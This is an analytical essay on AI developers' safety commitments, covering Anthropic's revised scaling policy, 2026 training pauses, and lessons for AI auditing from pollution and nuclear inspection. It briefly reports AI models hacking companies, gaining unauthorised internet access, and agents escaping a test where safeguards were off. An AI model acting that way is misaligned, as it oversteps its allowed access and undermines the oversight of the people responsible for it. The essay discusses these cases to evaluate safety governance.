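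The index does take into account some decisions that hurt the company making them. A reviewer praised Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance, which had led to its conflict with the Pentagon. But this praise counted towards a domain that also covers benchmark results, watermarks and privacy, and other comments criticised the company's military work. The resulting B− therefore doesn't show how much credit Anthropic got for accepting a loss.

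The three disputes provide more evidence of behaviour under pressure, although the sacrifices at stake differed. Google could have delayed Deep Think by a week and released it with the new evaluation. xAI would have had to retrain or withhold a coding model. On the strict reading of its framework, OpenAI would have had to limit its own staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex until it had better safeguards, while it was trying to regain the lead in AI coding. On OpenAI's reading, the rule required no sacrifice, so people who disagree about the wording will also disagree about whether the company broke a commitment when keeping it required a sacrifice.

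The first of OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 did involve a substantial sacrifice. In August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success, while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But the pause came after the Hugging Face break-in had made headlines. Anyone scoring the companies would need a list of the times a safety rule delayed a launch in order to credit pauses that no public failure had prompted, and at present only the companies could supply it.

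## AI companies that revised their commitments under competition

A scorecard measures a company against its current promises, so it can miss when the company replaces a demanding promise with an easier one. Since the start of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed an important commitment, for reasons related either to competition itself or to how expensive competing had become.

### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's non-profit

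In 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. These included a pledge not to pursue certain uses, among them weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without that pledge. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all made their models available to American defence or intelligence customers, so Google was leaving business to its rivals by holding back.

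OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control. When the restructuring took effect that October, the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, but it owned about 26% of the shares and the cap on investors' returns was gone. Investors who had agreed to put up $40 billion could have cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

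Nobody outside Google had any power over its weapons pledge, and Google dropped it in a day. OpenAI had to negotiate with state attorneys general, who oversee what happens to a charity's assets, and its non-profit kept much of its formal authority. It therefore helps to ask who else has to agree before a company can change a commitment. Anthropic could change its pause commitment without the agreement of anyone outside its own governing bodies.

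### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and consisted largely of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered levels, describing levels 2 and 3 in detail and leaving level 4 and above for later, when the company expected to know more.

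The pause commitment followed from this scheme. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the company as saying it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them.

Anthropic's pause commitment also had an escape clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund traced how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The exception now covered a fairly ordinary competitive situation, and most people who knew about the pause commitment had probably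 never read the footnote.

The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its level 3 safeguards, which include filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says they took a lot of coordination between departments, which had to build the filters into products, keep their running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Anthropic nevertheless describes the cost to the company as reasonable, so this was only a moderately hard test.

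### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table draws on the comparison by Williams and Freund.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, unless the escape clause applies | No such promise |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
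| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Required of Anthropic at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | Make a written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Pursue published goals once a model can fit two years of progress into one |
| Overall level of risk | No regular assessment | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
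| Plans for new safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Rivals' better safeguards | No general promise | A serious effort to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and cut back only what it had promised to do later. The Risk Reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally, which outsiders had known little about. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals are creating the same danger anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

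The policy requires outside review only when a model could do the work of a large, top-level research team and Anthropic judges that it has removed a significant amount from the public report. Williams and Freund say that until then the company will be "grading its own homework". However, Anthropic plans to have outsiders check each year whether it has followed its main procedures, and it has begun trial outside reviews of Risk Reports before the policy requires them.

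Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers. It dropped all references to hacking, which the old policy had kept under assessment but had not made a formal category. Anthropic did not explain these changes in the policy. Five months later, it disclosed that its models had hacked three companies. The disclosure is awkward for Anthropic, but it also gives some support to the company's argument that nobody can write a good list of thresholds and safeguards years in advance.

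Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. California's law binds the company to this document, so it is a better guide to what Anthropic will do than the voluntary policy. It is still a limited guide, because the law caps fines at $1 million per violation and lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

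### The case for giving up the promise

In its official explanation, Anthropic first says that it had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but they did not. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

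The second problem was that governments did less than Anthropic had hoped, and the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A company that kept the old promise could therefore have had to stop for years while others continued.

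Karnofsky also argues that the old policy gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because concluding that it had could lead to enormous burdens or even a pause. A Risk Report only has to describe the danger, so staff should find it easier to be honest when writing one. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was not at the company when it made the original promise.

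That seems right, but some of the pressure remains. A report that called Anthropic's newest model unacceptably dangerous would alarm customers, regulators and now shareholders. Its writers would no longer risk stopping the company, but they might still find reasons to soften it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change mainly on competitive grounds. He told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, a company that drops out of the race can no longer study the most advanced models or influence how others build them.

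The dispute depends partly on how much influence Anthropic would lose by pausing. In his November essay, Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, because recruits and customers come to expect them. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still do this to some extent. If so, Anthropic might lose some, but not all, of its influence by pausing for a few months. Kaplan's argument is more convincing against a pause that lasts for years.

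### The people who relied on it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy tied it to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not follow the Sirens. He had been questioning them about another promise, not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which he believed Anthropic had broken. Employees disputed that Anthropic had made this promise and pointed him to the scaling policy as the real one.

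Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange in which someone said the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused critics of not having read the policy. After version 3.0 appeared, he said he had meant only that the document stated the conditions, not that they would never change.

Habryka objects that Anthropic benefited from its promise to stop while that promise lasted. It gave safety-minded people a reason to work there and employees an answer to critics, and it may have made others readier to accept voluntary rules in place of law. He agrees that the old policy was unworkable, and thinks it would have been strange for Anthropic to stop only because it had once promised to. Mowshowitz shares the objection, and thinks a company that breaks a promise for a good reason should still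 face consequences for having made it. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to rely on it.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded much of this. He thought Hubinger's remark was a poor example, but wrote that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had presented the early commitments as far more ironclad than they were. He called this "pretty poor judgement". Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans based on those promises. Habryka himself says Karnofsky had always been clear about the limits of such promises.

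According to Thomas, many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before its release. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved version 3.0 only "very recently" before the announcement. Companies discuss many changes they never make, and publishing every draft would be impractical. Still, for about a year, an engineer considering a job at Anthropic knew less about the future of the pause commitment than many people already working there.

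### What each reading predicts

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the revision and became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that if Anthropic had reached a threshold without the required safeguards, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the danger even if it added a lot. Admitting in advance that it probably wouldn't pause seemed better to them than either option. They had never thought a pause was likely, so they felt they were losing less than other critics did.

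If Williams and Freund are right, Anthropic will be more open about danger and somewhat more likely to release a dangerous model. They would have reason to return to their first opinion if the Risk Reports turn bland, or if rivals drop their own pause commitments without offering anything in return.

If Karnofsky's reading is right, Anthropic will keep promises it can achieve without giving up too much, and may pause voluntarily if its leaders think a pause would help. He has written down when he would favour a pause, but only in a private document, so outsiders cannot later compare the company's conduct with it. Amodei made his promise publicly in his November essay, where he says he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is hardly more testable, because it depends on a change in the leaders' own beliefs.

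Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead in nearly all circumstances and to cite its rivals whenever stopping would be expensive. But he has much more hope that a company will take a stand now than that it will keep a promise to take one later. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms fits that distinction well. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period in a way that is "importantly costly".

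The evidence up to February fits both readings of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic built the level 3 safeguards, which were manageable, and gave up the later requirements before they came due. Karnofsky would call that learning which promises are sensible, and Habryka would call it keeping promises only until they become burdensome. Both expected this conduct, so it barely favours either reading (the likelihood ratio is close to one). Only a burdensome decision that Anthropic could easily have avoided could distinguish between them.

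### Forecasts made before the revision

Hermle and Leicht, two writers on AI policy, had predicted this in July 2024, arguing that companies would easily discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the computers needed to train a leading model cost so much that only investors and large technology firms can pay for them, and that these backers would not fund a company that might refuse to sell the result. A company that did not pursue profit as hard as its rivals would therefore fall behind, whatever its founders wanted.

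The prediction about Anthropic's most important promise proved correct nineteen months later, as did the prediction that public pressure would not save it. The word "easily" was less accurate, since Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and found the process long and laborious. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it had already built, although they annoyed some customers.

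The forecast is hard to score fairly because "inconvenient" has no fixed meaning. If a company keeps a policy, a defender of the forecast can say the policy was never inconvenient enough. Hermle and Leicht made a more testable claim, that companies would avoid publishing proposals that could hinder their own products. Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 call for laws that would slow or block the training of his company's models. Those laws would also bind his competitors, so he may expect to lose little, but this is not the lobbying that Hermle and Leicht described.

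Employees' statements were worse predictors, although the employees knew far more about the company than Hermle and Leicht did. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 its price had fallen to about 0%, even though Anthropic's models were by then arguably the most capable in the world. The employees may have reported their own intentions accurately, but employees' intentions are a poor guide to what an organization will do when its leaders decide that circumstances have changed.

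### The pauses of summer and autumn

Within months of the revision, both companies stopped some of their work. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for a planned two weeks. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

Neither pause came from a promise made years earlier, and a company indifferent to safety might also have paused after such failures, though perhaps for less time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

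Anthropic had paused too, but outsiders learned of it only on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents it disclosed in July, and had briefly stopped its own. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by September, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

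The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each group had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Like OpenAI's pauses, these measures followed failures. The late disclosure shows that outsiders can miss good conduct that requires sacrifice, as well as bad conduct. Anyone counting pauses from news reports in August would have credited OpenAI with one and Anthropic with none.

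### A hostile statement and a stock-market listing

By November, Anthropic's reputation for safety was very valuable to it and under attack. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

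The signatories agree on little else. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as Nate Soares, who wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who runs another AI company, also signed. So did the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index had given Anthropic the best grade of any company, though only a C+.

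One charge in the statement is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced version 3.0 with an explanation of what had failed, and newspapers covered it widely, so "quietly" does not describe that change. The word may fit earlier changes better. Mowshowitz says Anthropic altered some of the old policy's requirements when they became inconvenient, and the second version's broader escape clause seems to have attracted little attention. The charge of racing is harder to answer, since Anthropic does build the most capable models it can and uses them to develop the next ones.

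Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day. The closest response to the protest was Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, published on 30 November. He denied that his strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and he announced that the company had delayed its next model.

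Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reads part of the essay as a response to critics of self-improving AI. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic itself would try waiting 14 days. As in version 3.0, the company asks much more of the whole industry than it will do alone.

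### What Anthropic delayed in November

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Nolan's headline and opening sentence described a delayed release, but her article later described a delay in training. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was holding back a model's public release for six weeks and limiting staff use of it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data.

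Lotz's report matches Amodei's words, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei added that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

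The essay describes two other delays, which Johnson quotes but combines with this one. Anthropic had recently held back the general release of some new models because the programs that detect misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson's quotations don't include the length of either delay.

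A company that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately, while one that starts pretraining late loses none until the date the model would otherwise have been ready. The postponed launches may have cost Anthropic more revenue this year than the six-week pretraining delay that made headlines.

### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, or about a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress is equivalent to losing about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace.

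Those figures are based on the assumption that the company did nothing useful with the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause after such a public statement would be a serious deception that someone inside the company would probably expose. That is a reasonable point about an outright lie, but it is less reassuring if the schedule already had some slack, since employees might sincerely disagree about how much difference the delay had made.

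The staff moves are harder to explain as a normal part of the schedule. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security and monitoring work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people could otherwise have worked on making the next model more capable.

A company that slows down gives up less of its lead if its main competitor has slowed too. OpenAI had just lost about three and a half weeks to its own two pauses, although they affected different stages of development and don't correspond directly to a delay in pretraining.

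Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed at $106.45, up 15.9% for the day. If the delay caused the rise, even a company that cared only about its share price might have chosen it, so the decision would be weak evidence that Anthropic cared about anything else. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Buyers may have been responding to the rumours, and the price might have risen further without the delay.

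The timing is also mixed evidence. By announcing the delay eleven days after the listing, Anthropic made sure the news could not reduce the $81 billion it had raised. But it also risked upsetting new shareholders in its second week as a public company, and its managers could not have known that the shares would rise.

The delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses in one respect, because Anthropic says no failure prompted it. It also came nine months after the company stopped promising to do such things, which would surprise anyone who saw version 3.0 as simply a surrender to commercial pressure. The delay fits Karnofsky's view that the company can hold back when its leaders see a good reason, and Mowshowitz's view that a stand taken now is more likely than one promised for later. It does not support Hubinger's forecast, since the old policy did not force the decision.

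The six-week pause probably doesn't meet Mowshowitz's condition that a pause be long and costly. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, so six weeks is very short by his standard.

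Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a rival has released a stronger model by then, waiting longer will be a much harder test than the first six weeks were. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will find that difficult to interpret unless they know what standard of security and alignment the company set itself and whether it met that standard.

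## What makes outside audits truthful in other industries

An outside auditor could tell the public whether Anthropic had met its own security standard before it started pretraining in January. But companies usually pay the auditors who check them, as they did with Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies, so the public also needs a reason to trust the auditor.

Reputation may not be enough to keep auditors truthful, because a reputation for leniency brings in business when companies choose their own auditors. Economists working in India had an unusual chance to test experimentally whether different rules could change this incentive.

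### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. They could lose their licence for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors were presumably making up some readings.

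*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the economists ran with the board. The trial covered every plant required to hire a private auditor in two industrial regions, 473 in all. The economists randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

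Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, compared with only 19% in the colleges' checks.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. If auditors' errors all favoured the plants, a favourable report raised the chance that a reading was truly within the limit from 56% to only 66% under the old system (a likelihood ratio of about 1.5), and from about 62% to 92% under the new one (a ratio of about 7).

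Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The share of readings these firms reported as legal was 18 percentage points lower at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The trial therefore did not succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors, and a firm's record under one set of incentives would have been a poor guide to its honesty under the other.

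The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The 95% range is from almost zero to about 0.4. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

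### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every plant in the new system got all the reforms at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. Re-checks would do less good if auditors still needed plants to rehire them. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

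The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in that system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began, with no similar jump at other plants. But the bonuses began at the same time for all the plants in the system, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realised they could be re-checked again.

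The state later adopted part of the reform. J-PAL, the research centre behind the trial, announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that new guidelines required both random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work. 3ie, which had helped fund the trial, found in a follow-up, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), that random assignment and fixed fees had begun in January 2015. But four years later, the board's officials were still reviewing the reports themselves, and nobody was going back to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". Gujarat had changed whom the auditors depended on but left out the repeat measurements that would show whether they had become honest. The trial's results are therefore weak evidence of how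 truthful the state's audits have been since.

### Factory audits for global brands

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the certification standard prohibited, trapped some of them.

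*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Across audits of the same factory, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams, and graduate degrees made no clear difference.

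Nobody repeated these audits, so we can't tell from the figures whether a team that reported more violations found more of them or only recorded them more strictly. The effect of payment also looks small compared with the Gujarat results, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little control over the process.

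*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes an experiment that separated choosing an auditor from paying one. Participants acting as auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence suggested bad conditions. Those the supplier had only paid were not. Being chosen did not make participants think better of the supplier, so they seem to have been returning a favour. If people behave the same way outside the laboratory, a company could safely pay for its own audit as long as someone else picked the auditor. But the 8% gap that Short and colleagues found calls for caution, because a real auditing company may hope to get more work by satisfying whoever pays it.

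Independence alone doesn't make an auditor diligent. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones when inspecting its suppliers' factories. The brand was the factories' customer and would suffer if a scandal came out later. The closest equivalent in AI would be inspectors employed by a large customer, an insurer or a government. A developer's internal audit department would be more like a factory inspecting itself.

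### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the regulations was not enough. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards higher than the legal minimum.

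INPO has no legal power over its members and relies on peer pressure. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes its influence to highly critical private reviews and the personal involvement of the companies' chief executives. The companies have good reason to be strict with one another, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes them share the cost of a large accident, and Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, describes the plants as one another's insurers. Membership in INPO is voluntary, but leaving could be very expensive. Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, and *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether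 to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, inspects them and can fine their owners. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors based at the plants had to read INPO's reports and check that the owner had told the NRC about every significant safety problem in them, but they could not keep the reports or use them as grounds for enforcement. This arrangement probably made it easier for plant staff to be frank with INPO and harder for an owner to hide a serious fault from the government.

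The plants did improve. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years. But a reactor that runs steadily also earns more, and an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of INPO's advice therefore paid for itself, so following it rarely tested whether a plant would lose money to comply.

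### Is INPO a closed club?

The public can't read INPO's evaluations, so outsiders have to take its strictness largely on trust. GAO also counted about twelve occasions in two years when the regulator, the NRC, decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. The NRC had also cut back one kind of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar.

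A regulator in the background offers less protection if it is too friendly with the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, accused the NRC of a "pro-industry tilt" and of leaving some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He is in a position to know, but he was also citing the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer government inspections.

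No American nuclear plant has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since INPO began. That is some evidence that the arrangement works, but federal auditors counted more than 150 incidents from 2001 to 2006 in which plants fell short of acceptable safety guidelines. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the regulator's, or from the owners' wish to keep their reactors running, because every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO and there are no similar plants outside it for comparison.

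New reactor companies may show how much the model depends on its original members. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to a framework designed for larger reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have no income from a running plant to lose if the public turns against nuclear power. AI developers may also face less of this shared risk, since a scandal at one could send customers to its rivals.

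### Conditions for a truthful audit

The strongest evidence is for taking the choice of auditor away from the company under audit, which both the Gujarat trial and the laboratory experiment support. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules for environmental audits, although those rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns. Random assignment works best with many qualified auditors, and Gujarat had 42 firms in the trial's first year. Where auditors need a long time to understand a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year. However, auditors report fewer violations when they return to a factory, which is a reason to replace them eventually.

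Whose money pays for the audit seems to matter less than whether the payer can reward a lenient auditor. A company could pay into a common fund at a fixed rate, as long as the fee covered the work and the company could not cut the fee or withhold later business after a bad report.

Auditors also need access to more than the company chooses to show them. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* cites an analysis of 235,000 violations in factory audits. Only 935 were specific to gender, and the most common of those were easy for an auditor to detect. India's new rules give auditors working for the government the right to enter sites, take samples and see relevant documents. INPO gets close access partly because it keeps its findings private, so making every finding public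 could lead companies to show inspectors less.

Someone with nothing to gain from agreeing with the auditor should repeat part of the work. The engineering colleges in Gujarat suited this role because they could not compete to audit the same plants, but Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors after a few years. Re-checking also requires something a second person can measure. A college could repeat a chimney reading ten days later, but two auditors might reasonably disagree about whether a company's managers had taken a safety warning seriously.

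Finally, a bad finding has to have consequences the company wants to avoid. Gujarat's board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants made almost all the improvement in the trial. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

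## Outside checks on AI developers

Outsiders can check some of an AI developer's safety claims almost as directly as the engineering colleges in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings. Other claims depend on records that only the company holds, or on decisions it hasn't made yet.

### What an auditor can confirm

| What the company claims | How an outsider could check | What would remain uncertain |
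|---|---|---|
| Its model lacks a dangerous ability | Test the model | Whether better testing would find the ability |
| Its safeguards work | Attack them, and confirm that they are switched on | Whether they stay on after the audit |
| It monitors its own use of unreleased models | Examine logs and interview staff | Whether the logs are complete |
| It gives a certain share of its resources to safety | Compare the figure with staffing and computing records | What counts as safety work |
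| It will stop if the danger becomes too great | No check can settle this in advance | Whether it will stop |

Capabilities look easiest to check, because an outsider can show that a model has an ability by giving it a task that it completes. If the model fails, though, the tester may just not have gotten the best out of it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When the company later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, it rose to about 0.72.

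Developers publish too little for outsiders to spot such problems reliably. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests of their models with a checklist of what such reports should contain. None of the reports included sample questions, full details of how the company had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a concrete description of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

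An auditor can test a safeguard by trying to get past it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The auditor also needs to know that the safeguard is on wherever the model is running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test during which the company had left its existing safeguards off. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

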